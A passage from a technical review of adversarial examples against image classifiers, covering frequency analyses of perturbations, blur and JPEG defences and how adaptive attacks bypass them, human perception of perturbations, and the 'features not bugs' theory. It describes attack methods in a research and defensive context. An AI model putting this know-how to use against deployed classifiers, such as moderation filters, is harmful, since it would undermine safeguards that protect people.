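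Yin and colleagues also added one wave at a time to the images and recorded the error rate for each. The waves had an L2 norm of 4, much stronger than the usual attack budget of 0.5. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network made far fewer errors at high frequencies but slightly more at the very lowest. This fits the shift in the perturbations toward lower frequencies, since an attack has to use whatever the network still responds to. The adversarially trained network also did worse on images with artificial fog, which mostly alters low frequencies. It scored 72.6%, against 90.0% for the ordinary network.

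Later work also found this shift, at least on CIFAR-10. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed the high frequencies from both perturbed and clean images and compared networks' accuracy on the two sets. When only low frequencies remained, ordinary convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, had almost the same accuracy on both sets, while the accuracy of adversarially trained ones already differed between them.

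### Measures that depend on the photograph

Some evidence for the high-frequency view comes from measures that compare the perturbation with the image's own content. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) computed the relative change in each DCT coefficient for 200 CIFAR-10 images under several attacks in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*. The changes were largest at middle and high frequencies. But dividing by the image's own coefficients almost guarantees this, because they are usually much smaller at those frequencies. Adding 1 to a low-frequency coefficient of 100 changes it by 1%, while adding 1 to a high-frequency coefficient of 0.5 changes it by 200%.

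The same problem affects a more surprising finding. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* that perturbations lie mainly in the high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands. They used wavelets, which are short, localised waves, to split each image into a low and a high band, then repeated the split on every band twice, giving eight bands. In each band they measured the cosine similarity between the clean and the perturbed image, which is 1 when the two have the same pattern and falls as the perturbation disturbs it. Averaged over three datasets and two attacks, the similarity was 0.9996 in the lowest band and 0.770 in the highest. It was smallest, at 0.647, in the upper half of a low-frequency band.

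Cosine similarity again measures the perturbation relative to the photograph. If the two are unrelated within a band, a similarity of 0.647 means that the perturbation there is about 1.2 times as strong as the image content. A similarity of 0.9996 means that it is about 3% as strong, but photographs have so much energy in the lowest band that this could still be a large amount. The finding therefore shows where perturbations are strongest relative to the image, which may not be where most of their energy lies.

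The similarity measurements also do not show which frequencies are best for an attack. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues built a black-box attack that changes only chosen frequency bands and tested it on a CIFAR-10 network. The lowest-frequency band, where similarity had been almost perfect, was the most effective single band, with a 95.5% success rate. The band with the lowest similarity reached only 63.7%. Combining these two with a third band raised the success rate to 99.5%.

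### The dataset, the network and the attack

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argued in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that whether adversarial perturbations are high-frequency or low-frequency depends on the dataset. They took the gradient of the highest logit with respect to the perturbation, applied the DCT and averaged over many images. For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the gradient was strongest towards the high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted it towards lower frequencies. For ImageNet and its reduced version, TinyImageNet, the gradient was already at low and middle frequencies before any adversarial training. The pattern was similar for other network designs, other image sizes and L2 attacks.

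Another of their experiments, in which they trained networks on images with 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies deleted, suggests why. Accuracy on normal images fell by about 2% for CIFAR-10, 10% for TinyImageNet and 35% for ImageNet. ImageNet networks apparently depend on low-frequency information much more than CIFAR-10 networks do.

More recent measurements support part of this. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compared PGD perturbations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that an ordinary ImageNet network relied less on high frequencies than an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but more on middle frequencies than an adversarially trained ImageNet network.

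Other results appear to conflict with this. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured PGD perturbations at 4/255 on ImageNet networks and found little energy at the lowest frequencies and more towards the high end. However, the paper describes summing the energy at each frequency over all directions, and on that measure even random noise would have more energy at higher frequencies. This way of summing may therefore explain at least part of the disagreement.

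The attack method also affects which frequencies a perturbation uses. FGSM and PGD with an L∞ budget keep only the sign of the gradient, and Maiya and colleagues point out that this step moves some low-frequency content into higher frequencies. The sign of a sine wave is a square wave, which jumps between two values and has about a fifth of its energy above its basic frequency. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) instead searches for perturbations in the compressed code of an image generator and then decodes them into pixels. On 100 images, nearly all of the decoded perturbations' energy was at low frequencies, while attacks that changed the pixels directly spread theirs more widely. Detectors therefore cannot rely on perturbations having a particular spectrum, as Yin and colleagues had already warned.

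### Attacks restricted to one band

To find out which frequencies can fool a classifier, and not just which ones an unrestricted attack happens to use, researchers restrict the attack to chosen frequencies. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, did this with the DCT on 299 × 299 ImageNet images. At each step of a PGD-like attack, they deleted every coefficient outside a chosen set. One version kept the lowest 128 × 128 coefficients, about 18% of the total. Others kept the same number of middle, high or randomly chosen coefficients, which separates the effect of low frequencies from the effect of having fewer coefficients to use.

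The attack restricted to low frequencies always did better than the attacks with other frequency restrictions. Against an ordinary network, it did worse than the unrestricted attack. But it often did better than the unrestricted attack against the best defences from a 2017 competition, which combined adversarial training with a step that cleaned up the image. The defended networks were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones. Adversarial training had apparently protected them mainly against higher frequencies, so an attack with few steps did better if it searched only the low frequencies. The perturbation budget was large, at 16/255, and people could see the low-frequency perturbations.

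This advantage did not extend to CIFAR-10. The attack's success rate against the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues at 8/255 fell from 54.6% with all 32 × 32 coefficients to 37.0% with the lowest 8 × 8. It still kept about two-thirds of its success rate with a sixteenth of the coefficients. Sharma and colleagues attribute the drop to the small images, which have a much narrower range of frequencies.

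The competition defences are now obsolete, but a network that resists ordinary PGD may still be weak in a frequency band that PGD seldom searches. Maiya and colleagues confirmed this by training networks on perturbations restricted to a single frequency. These networks resisted attacks at their training frequency. Training at middle or high frequencies also protected against a fairly wide range of other frequencies, while training at low frequencies protected against fewer.

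Two studies of models that combine images and text differ on how effective low-frequency perturbations are. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) ran restricted PGD on vision-language models at 8/255, with 400 samples, and low-frequency perturbations succeeded almost as often as high-frequency ones (79.0% versus 82.3%). *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) found that CLIP, which matches images with captions, was far more sensitive to middle and high frequencies. A low-frequency perturbation needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency one at 2/255.

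The models and measures differ, but the perturbation budgets could explain much of the gap. At 8/255, both kinds of perturbation changed about 95% of the vision-language models' answers, so even a large difference in efficiency would hardly show, though it would at 2/255. If the budgets do explain the gap, high-frequency perturbations can fool CLIP with a smaller change to the image, but low-frequency ones also work when the attacker can make a larger change.

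### Do classifiers use detail that people ignore?

The best argument for the high-frequency view is that classifiers learn to use fine detail. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency part, which looked almost the same as the original to a person, and a high-frequency part, which was barely recognisable. For some images, the network labelled the original and the high-frequency part correctly but mislabelled the low-frequency part. Fine detail can be informative about the class, so a network that uses it is not simply memorising noise. But an attacker can then change the network's answer by altering detail that people ignore.

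Wang, Wu and colleagues derive a trade-off from this. Suppose a person gives an image and its low-frequency version the same label, but a network gives them different labels. The network must be wrong about at least one of them. If the budget is large enough to turn the original into its low-frequency version, the network cannot be both accurate and robust on that image. The argument is valid but applies only to such images and budgets that large. It does not imply that smaller perturbations must be high-frequency.

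High frequencies contain a great deal of usable information, but a network trained only on them classifies complete images poorly. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained networks on either the low or the high frequencies of CIFAR-10 images and tested them on complete images. With one choice of cutoff between the two, the low-frequency network scored 75.2% and the high-frequency network 10.0%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Yin and colleagues filtered both the training and the test images. Their ImageNet networks reached more than 50% accuracy from high-frequency detail that was nearly invisible to people, and more than 30% from pictures that looked like blobs of colour.

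Smoothing the first-layer filters of an ordinary network, which makes them respond less to fine detail, improved its robustness only slightly. This suggests that reliance on fine detail is not the main cause of the vulnerability. Wang, Wu and colleagues tried this after noticing that adversarially trained networks have smoother first-layer filters. Under PGD at 0.03 (about 8/255), smoothing raised accuracy from 0.3% to 8.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. The adversarially trained network scored 40.3% under the same attack.

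In a more careful test in 2026, Shao and colleagues studied networks trained to match brain scans of people looking at pictures, which makes the networks somewhat more robust, along with control networks. Across all of these networks, robustness correlated with the share of perturbation energy in certain frequency bands. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly, was 0.98 for the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image, which people depend on to recognise objects. It was 0.87 below 3.5 cycles and −0.81 between 56 and 112.

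Shao and colleagues then tried to make networks robust by changing the frequencies directly. They trained new networks on image sets in which 30% or 50% of the images had one frequency band left intact and the rest scrambled. Steering networks towards the band from 28 to 56 cycles made them less robust, despite the correlation of 0.98. Steering them towards low frequencies helped a little at best, although it shifted their perturbation spectra much further than guidance from brain scans had. Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequencies is probably a by-product of whatever makes the brain-guided networks robust. Scrambling training images is only one way to steer a network, but this result and the one from smoothed filters are both evidence against frequency as the main cause.

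### Blurring and JPEG compression

Blurring removes some perturbations. Chen and colleagues tested ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images perturbed with PGD, and the networks scored 0%. They then deleted the frequencies above a cutoff from these images. As they lowered the cutoff, accuracy rose to about 40%, then fell because the filter was also deleting the objects. Filtering worked less well for vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Even when only low frequencies remained, their accuracy was 10 to 20 points lower on perturbed images than on clean ones.

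JPEG compression cuts the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block and rounds every coefficient to a multiple of a step size, with larger steps for higher frequencies. Suppose a high-frequency coefficient has a step of 40 and a perturbation raises it from 5 to 14. Both values round to 0, so the perturbation disappears. If a low-frequency coefficient has a step of 10 and a perturbation raises it from 47 to 56, the values round to 50 and 60, so the change grows slightly, from 9 to 10.

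A blur is a weighted average of neighbouring pixels, so an adaptive attacker can compute the gradient through the blur and the classifier together. That gradient is close to zero for fine detail, which the blur removes, so PGD concentrates the perturbation in the frequencies that pass through. JPEG compression is a little harder to attack this way because its rounding step has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, but attackers can substitute a smooth approximation for the rounding.

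Yin and colleagues argued in 2019 that an ordinary network is vulnerable at nearly every frequency, so an attacker who searches only the low frequencies should find errors easily, and removing the high ones cannot make the network robust. Experiments by Sharma and colleagues support this, even though they computed their perturbations on the network alone, without the defences that cleaned up the image. One of those defences smoothed the image. Another, the competition's winner, used a trained noise remover, which gave no extra protection against low-frequency perturbations.

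The early reports of success with blurring and JPEG compression were therefore true of the perturbations tested, which nobody had designed to survive the filter. Maiya and colleagues add that most of those experiments used CIFAR-10, where perturbations have more high-frequency content, and that the results were much less convincing on larger images. Filtering also lowers accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues found that a low-pass filter reduced it from 96.3% to 92.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.2% to 70.8% on ImageNet, even though the networks had been trained with the filter in place.

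### Compression before the attack

Phones and social media platforms compress most pictures before a classifier receives them. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on images that were already compressed. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, accuracy under an FGSM attack was 23.4% without compression, 45.9% when images were compressed after the attack, and 8.5% when they were compressed before it.

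Their explanation is that compression discards information the classifier was using, so the image starts with a smaller margin. They tested this on points near 100 correctly labelled images. As the JPEG quality fell from 95 to 10, the classifier labelled fewer of these points correctly, and the average margin shrank.

The size of the amplification is less certain. Evans and colleagues give two figures for plain FGSM in what appears to be the same CIFAR-100 test, 23.4% and 10.0%. Compressing first therefore lowered accuracy by either 15 percentage points or less than two, relative to plain FGSM. The differences look much larger on ImageNet, but they list a default budget of 0.02 for the attacks after compression and 0.01 or less for the plain attacks. Their comparison on a CIFAR-100 network is more informative because it uses equal budgets. The table gives the accuracy that remained.

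| L∞ budget | FGSM | JPEG, then FGSM | PGD | JPEG, then PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.1% | 38.2% | 28.5% | 22.1% |
| 0.04 | 22.8% | 19.5% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 0.06 | 10.0% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.08 | 4.5% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Compression helped the attacker at every budget where accuracy had not already reached zero, but by at most about six points. Some of that gain may come from the compression alone, which lowers accuracy without any attack. The budget covers only the change made after compression, so the final image can differ from the original by more than the budget allows.

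Adversarially trained networks were affected too. Evans and colleagues attacked six of them with PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-100, and accuracy was 4.5 to 8.2 points lower when the images had been JPEG-compressed before the attack than when they were uncompressed. Robustness scores measured on uncompressed images may therefore be several points too high for a classifier that mostly receives JPEGs.

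## When people can see the perturbation

Many people can see a perturbation of 8/255, the usual budget on CIFAR-10, although many papers call adversarial perturbations imperceptible. In experiments, people usually missed perturbations of 1/255 or 2/255, but they noticed from 39% to more than 80% of those at 8/255, depending on the pictures and the task. Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call the perturbations in their dataset imperceptible.

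Perturbations can also sway people's judgement of what a picture resembles. The effect is a few percentage points at perturbation sizes that make most ordinary classifiers fail outright.

### Fine grain and busy texture

The just noticeable difference is the smallest change that a person can perceive. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* (2026) gives a common approximation, a generalised form of Weber's law:

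$$\mathrm{JND}(X) = kX + \Delta X_s .$$

Here $X$ is the strength of the existing signal, $k$ is a constant that depends on the type of stimulus, and $\Delta X_s$ is a small extra amount that matters when the signal is faint. The stronger the signal, therefore, the larger a change must be before people notice it.

The threshold also depends on spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field. A degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length. The contrast of a pattern is the difference between its lightest and darkest parts divided by their sum. Contrast sensitivity is one divided by the lowest contrast a person can see, so a threshold of 0.5% means a sensitivity of 200. Sensitivity peaks at roughly two to five cycles per degree and falls steeply for finer patterns, partly because the eye's optics blur them. Beyond about 50 or 60 cycles per degree,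 people see an even grey at any contrast.

Whether a person can see a perturbation depends on viewing distance as well as on the pixels. Suppose an image 256 pixels wide takes up 15 cm of a screen 60 cm away. It spans about 14 degrees, or 18 pixels per degree. The finest pattern it can contain, in which neighbouring pixels alternate, therefore has 9 cycles per degree. From twice as far away, the same pattern has 18 cycles per degree and needs several times as much contrast to be visible. A viewer who steps back may stop seeing a perturbation even though the classifier's input hasn't changed.

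Much of a typical perturbation is fine grain, which makes it harder to see than a perturbation with the same budget restricted to low frequencies. Perturbations also change red, green and blue separately, so part of the grain varies in colour, and people are even less sensitive to fine detail in colour than in brightness.

A pattern is harder to see on top of another pattern of similar frequency and direction, an effect called masking. Noise that is obvious in a clear sky can be invisible in gravel or fur. Weber's law roughly describes this too, with the contrast of the texture as $X$. An attacker could exploit masking by changing only the textured parts of a picture, but has no reason to under an L∞ budget, which allows the same maximum change at every pixel.

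### L∞, SSIM and LPIPS

Raising every value in a patch of clear sky by 8 brightness levels only makes the sky a little lighter. Raising a random half of the values by 8 and lowering the rest by 8 makes it grainy, even though both changes have an L∞ norm of 8 and equal L2 norms.

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Zhou Wang and colleagues introduced in 2004, tells these cases apart. It compares small patches of two images and averages the results. For patches $x$ and $y$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$,

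$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)} .$$

Identical patches score 1. The constants, usually about 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit images, keep the fraction stable when a patch is very dark or very smooth. If the sky has a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 2, the lighter version scores 0.998 and the grainy one 0.51. On a patch of grass with a standard deviation of 30, the same grain scores 0.97, so SSIM includes a rough form of masking. But it compares the images position by position, so shifting a detailed picture by a pixel or two can lower the score sharply even though hardly anyone would notice the shift.

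Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which Richard Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares two images by their effects on a neural network. The program runs both images through a classifier, often an early network called AlexNet, and records the outputs of several layers. At each position in a layer, it rescales the list of outputs to length 1, so that only their relative sizes count. It then divides each layer's values by the square root of the number of positions, which stops large layers from dominating. If $\phi(x)$ is the resulting list for image $x$, the distance is

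$$d(x_1,x_2) = \|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2 .$$

The original version also applies weights learned from human judgements to the outputs. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) left those weights out and tested how well the distance predicts what people notice. Participants saw two pictures for a second each, separated by a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and said whether they were the same or different. When the pictures differed, one was an ImageNet photograph and the other was a version of it perturbed by one of seven attacks at one of three strengths. The study collected 14,000 judgements. Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs "different", which is the false-alarm rate.

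Laidlaw and colleagues compared these judgements with L2, SSIM and LPIPS. LPIPS computed with AlexNet matched them best, with a correlation of 0.94, and even LPIPS computed with an untrained network did better than L2. The researchers did not give a correlation for L∞, but found that L∞ and L2 distances varied widely between kinds of attack, while LPIPS distances were similar for attacks that people noticed about equally often. The correlation of 0.94 is between averages for groups of images, so LPIPS may be less reliable for a single image.

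The table shows how often people noticed three of the attacks and how often each attack fooled a classifier trained to resist it. The L∞ and L2 limits are in brightness levels out of 255.

| Limit on the attack | Pairs called "different" | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, 2 | 7% | 30.4% |
| L∞, 4 | 11% | 44.3% |
| L∞, 8 | 39% | 55.7% |
| L2, 600 | 8% | 40.6% |
| L2, 1,200 | 12% | 59.0% |
| L2, 2,400 | 51% | 88.5% |
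| LPIPS, 0.25 | 14% | 76.5% |
| LPIPS, 0.5 | 27% | 98.4% |
| LPIPS, 1 | 45% | 100.0% |

With an LPIPS limit of 0.5, the attack succeeded far more often than the L∞ attack at 8/255, and people noticed it less often. The classifiers differed, so the success rates are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Keeping the L∞ norm small therefore does not reliably lead an attacker to the most damaging change people would overlook. LPIPS does not measure visibility exactly either. A second attack with the same limit was visible in only 9% of pairs, perhaps because its changes stayed further below the limit.

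### How often people notice

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people recruited online to spot perturbations in photographs of birds. The instructions paired a clean image with one perturbed at 8/255, then another clean image with one perturbed at 1/255, to show that the task could be hard. Each participant then judged 50 images, one at a time, as perturbed or not. The images were ten photographs, each shown clean and perturbed at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. The perturbations came from attacks on one of two standard networks.

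| Budget | How often participants spotted the perturbation |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | Almost never |
| 2/255 | Poorly |
| 4/255 | In a majority of cases |
| 8/255 | In more than 80% of cases |

Four-fifths of the images were perturbed, so a participant who always answered "perturbed" would have been right 80% of the time. This strategy cannot explain the results, because it would have produced the same detection rate at every budget. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) describes a design that removes the problem. For each perturbed image, participants compare four pairs: perturbed then clean, clean then perturbed, both clean, and both perturbed. Guessing or always choosing the same answer then gives an average accuracy of 50%.

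The rate of more than 80% at 8/255 is about twice the 39% that Laidlaw and colleagues found. Redgrave and Czajka's participants had seen an example of what to look for and viewed every bird in several versions, whereas Laidlaw's participants had one second for each picture. Bird photographs also often have smooth backgrounds, which would hide less of the grain, although neither study isolated this effect.

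Studies of other kinds of pictures gave results between these two, or lower. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared original and perturbed faces side by side, with the option of answering that the two were the same. At a budget of 8/255, they picked the perturbed face 60.8% of the time. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), online workers viewed single faces and judged whether each had been digitally altered. The majority verdict of 11 workers was right for only 47% of faces at a budget of 10 brightness levels and for 64% at 16.

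People may notice a change without minding it. *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) asked 36 people to rate the difference between pairs of images from 1 (not perceptible) to 3 (perceptible and annoying). The average rating stayed below 2 for perturbation budgets up to 8 levels and rose above 2.5 at 16 and 32.

Redgrave and Czajka argue that perturbations at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as fully successful attacks, and that smaller ones are more dangerous where human operators check the images. Their own results support the claim about smaller perturbations. An ordinary network labelled 73.7% of clean bird photographs correctly, but only 0.15% after an attack at 1/255, which participants almost always missed. But a visible perturbation makes an attack less successful only if somebody looks at the image and suspects tampering. A moderation filter processes most images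 without human review, and a person who has never seen adversarial grain may mistake it for poor compression.

A robust classifier can force the attacker to make a more visible change. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) reports that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to work reliably and efficiently against robust networks. Hardening a classifier can therefore help human reviewers notice an attack even when it does not stop it.

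### Being swayed by a perturbation

A person can notice grain in a photograph of a dog and still be certain that it shows a dog. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether perturbations affect people's judgement at all, using tasks in which the obvious content of the picture helped less than usual.

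In the first experiment, 38 people saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast random patterns that cut short their visual processing. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". Each perturbation pushed an ensemble of networks toward the wrong label, with a large budget of 32/255. For comparison, people also saw pictures with the same perturbation flipped upside down. Flipping preserves the perturbation's size and general texture but breaks its alignment with the picture, which removes most of its effect on networks. People made more errors with the unflipped perturbations, by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points.

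The perturbation could have caused some of those errors by hiding useful details. Without a time limit on the cat-and-dog task, people still mislabeled 13.5% of the adversarial images and 8.9% of the flipped controls. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the effect. Also, because people had only two labels to choose from, their answers can't show whether a dog looked more like a cat or just less like a dog.

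Three further experiments, with 389, 396 and 389 participants, used perturbation budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 and no time limit. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named class. Using the same photograph meant that its real content could not favour either version.

| Experiment | The two versions | Estimated bias above the 50% expected by chance |
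|---|---|---|
| 2 | Perturbed toward the photograph's true class, and away from it | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | Perturbed toward a wrong class, and with the same perturbation flipped left to right | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | Perturbed toward one wrong class, and toward another | 5 to 7 points |

Each design covers a weakness in the others. In experiment 2, a perturbation might make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. The flipped control in experiment 3 has the same size and statistics as the unflipped perturbation, but the unflipped version looked more distorted, so people might have chosen by distortion. A separate test indicated that they had not. In experiment 4, the researchers asked two different questions about the same pair of pictures, such as which looked more like a sheep and which looked more like a chair. People's preferences changed with the question, and a general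 preference for sharper or noisier pictures could not explain that change.

The bias grew with the budget but was already measurable at 2/255. In experiment 4 at that budget, people chose the version that the networks favoured 52% of the time, while a network that was not used to compute the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. Even at 16/255, people made relatively few errors when they had to name what a single picture showed rather than compare pictures.

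Veerabadran and colleagues found no evidence that conspicuous perturbations, such as texture in an empty sky, swayed people more than less conspicuous ones. Visibility and influence may therefore depend on different properties of a perturbation. In a fifth experiment, with a perturbation size of 16/255, people preferred perturbations computed on vision transformers to those computed on convolutional networks, at a rate 10 to 13 points above chance. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, so part of their influence may come from resembling real contours.

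The researchers computed these perturbations on several networks at once and made them work under rotation, resizing and shifting, because participants would view them on different screens. For experiments 1 to 4 they also added a layer that imitates blurring in the eye, though they could not detect a reliably strong gain from it. The perturbations were therefore not typical products of PGD, and one computed quickly for a single network might influence people less.

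### Do people and classifiers agree?

Earlier claims of agreement between people and machines were much stronger. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess the label a network had given an image. They mostly used "fooling" images, meaningless-looking patterns that a network confidently labels as, say, a bagel. In one experiment with 48 possible labels, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

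In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected that this figure counts the participants who agreed with the network but not how often each one agreed. With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing gives one match on average, so a participant with two matches was above chance and counted as agreeing. Participants guessing at random would have scored about 45% by that method. The average participant in the experiment matched the network on 10.1% of the images, against 2.1% by chance. None of the 335 people in that experiment and a close variant agreed with the network on half of the images.

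The same gap appears for handwritten digits that an attacker had altered, which are closer to the perturbations studied in this field. Zhou and Firestone reported that 89% of participants identified the network's wrong answer at above-chance rates. Dujmović and colleagues calculated an average agreement of 16%, against 11.1% by chance. Both figures are correct, because participants had a real but weak tendency to agree with the network.

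How often people agreed with a network's label for a fooling image depended on the other labels offered. A network labelled one picture, a fluorescent orange curve, "volcano". People can reach that answer by elimination if the other choices are a bagel and a keyboard, but less easily if they are a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Dujmović and colleagues selected ten fooling images and gave people four labels for each, so guessing would give 25% agreement. Agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives and 28.5% with alternatives that shared visible features with the picture. For static-like images that the researchers generated, agreement was no better than chance.

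These results do not refute the later experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, which used small changes to real photographs and controlled for guessing from obvious features. In a comment on an earlier report of the experiment with briefly shown pictures, Dujmović and colleagues accepted the effect as real but noted that human accuracy fell by less than 10%, while networks mislabelled the same images with high confidence. Both groups agree that people share some of the networks' sensitivities but are affected far less.

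### Robust classifiers and human categories

If ordinary classifiers fail because they use cues that people ignore, we might expect a classifier that resists perturbations to see more as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four ImageNet networks adversarially trained at 4/255. They searched an image generator's inputs for ones that produced pictures two of the networks would confidently label differently, such as "lion" and "race car". For each of the 1,008 resulting pictures, ten people from a group of 60 chose between the two labels.

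On pictures made to divide the networks, the four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority vote of other participants predicted the same choices with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy. The networks' average had to be about 50%, because the two networks compared on each picture always disagreed, so exactly one of them matched each human answer. The low scores are therefore weaker evidence against the networks than they seem, but they do show that no network did clearly better than the others.

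A fairer comparison uses networks that the search did not target. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust classifiers on all the pictures. On average, these classifiers agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not reliably agree more with people. Adversarial training keeps a classifier's answers stable within a small budget around each training photograph, but it does not directly train the classifier on pictures farther away, where people still have clear opinions.

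*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) examined the converse case, in which a large, visible change makes an image hard for people to recognise but leaves the classifier's correct answer intact. On CIFAR-10, the classifier kept the right label with nearly 100% confidence even when the change had an L2 norm of 16, 32 times the standard budget. In a pilot with five people, recognition fell from 85% on clean images to 8% at that size, and participants answered "cannot tell" in 83% of cases. The pilot collected only 12 judgements at that size, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop is too large to be due to chance. Adversarial training did not help, since a network with 45% robust accuracy against ordinary small perturbations still kept its label on every one of these images.

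## Why trained networks are sensitive to such small changes

The linear argument shows how thousands of tiny changes add up when a classifier's margin responds a little to every pixel value, but it does not explain why training produces networks that respond this way. Researchers still disagree, and this section covers four explanations: fragile patterns in the training images, interference between features inside the network, very large class regions in the space of images, and decisions that rest on a small part of the available information. Two papers from 2026 examine how much of the sensitivity follows from a network's design or from the number of pixels alone.

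### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that perturbations work by changing patterns that do help to identify the class. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it learns any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns people cannot see. If a faint texture occurs in most cat photographs and few dog photographs, using it makes the classifier more accurate. An attacker can then make the classifier label a dog as a cat by adding that texture to the dog's picture.

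Their definitions use two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 .$$

It is robustly useful if some of that correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

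A non-robust feature correlates with the correct label on clean images, but an attacker can reverse that correlation with a small perturbation. Suppose the texture averages +0.5 on cats and −0.5 on dogs, and the perturbation budget lets an attacker shift it by 0.8. Its correlation with the label is 0.5 on clean images and −0.3 under attack, so a classifier that uses it does better on clean images and worse on perturbed ones.

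To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. For each training image, they chose a different target class and computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network return that class. They then labelled the perturbed image as the target class. A new network trained on these images got good accuracy on clean test images with their true labels.

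In one version, the target followed a fixed rule, such as birds to "cat" and cats to "deer". A network that learned only the visible shapes in this set would label every clean cat "deer" and score close to zero. To recognise clean cats, it had to learn the features of a cat from faint perturbations to pictures of birds. The perturbations therefore contained real information about the target class. This would also explain transfer, since separately trained networks are likely to learn many of the same fragile features.

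Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features. They altered a randomly chosen image until an adversarially trained network's last internal layer responded to it as to another training image, then gave it the other image's label. Networks trained normally on the resulting images had some robustness. When the researchers used an ordinary network to make the images instead, networks trained on them still classified well but had almost no robustness.

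Some perturbations do not fit this account, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call these adversarial bugs, meaning perturbations that exploit weaknesses specific to one set of weights. To identify bugs, they trained four more networks with the same design and data but different random starting weights. If a perturbation changes the four networks' average output about as much as a real change of class would, it has altered features that all the networks use. If it hardly changes the average, it is a bug. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of successful perturbations were bugs when only small perturbations were allowed, but most used shared features when larger ones were allowed.

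Bugs are also less stable. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured perturbed images, as they had during training. Images with ordinary perturbations at 16/255 kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Images with perturbations they had designed not to transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

The attempt to remove fragile features has held up less well than the experiment with the mislabelled training set. When Crawford and colleagues repeated it, ordinary training on the altered images gave a robust accuracy of 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the altered images still contained fragile features. This would explain the gap without contradicting the theory, but it leaves largely untested the key prediction that a training set without such features produces a robust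 network.

### Superposition

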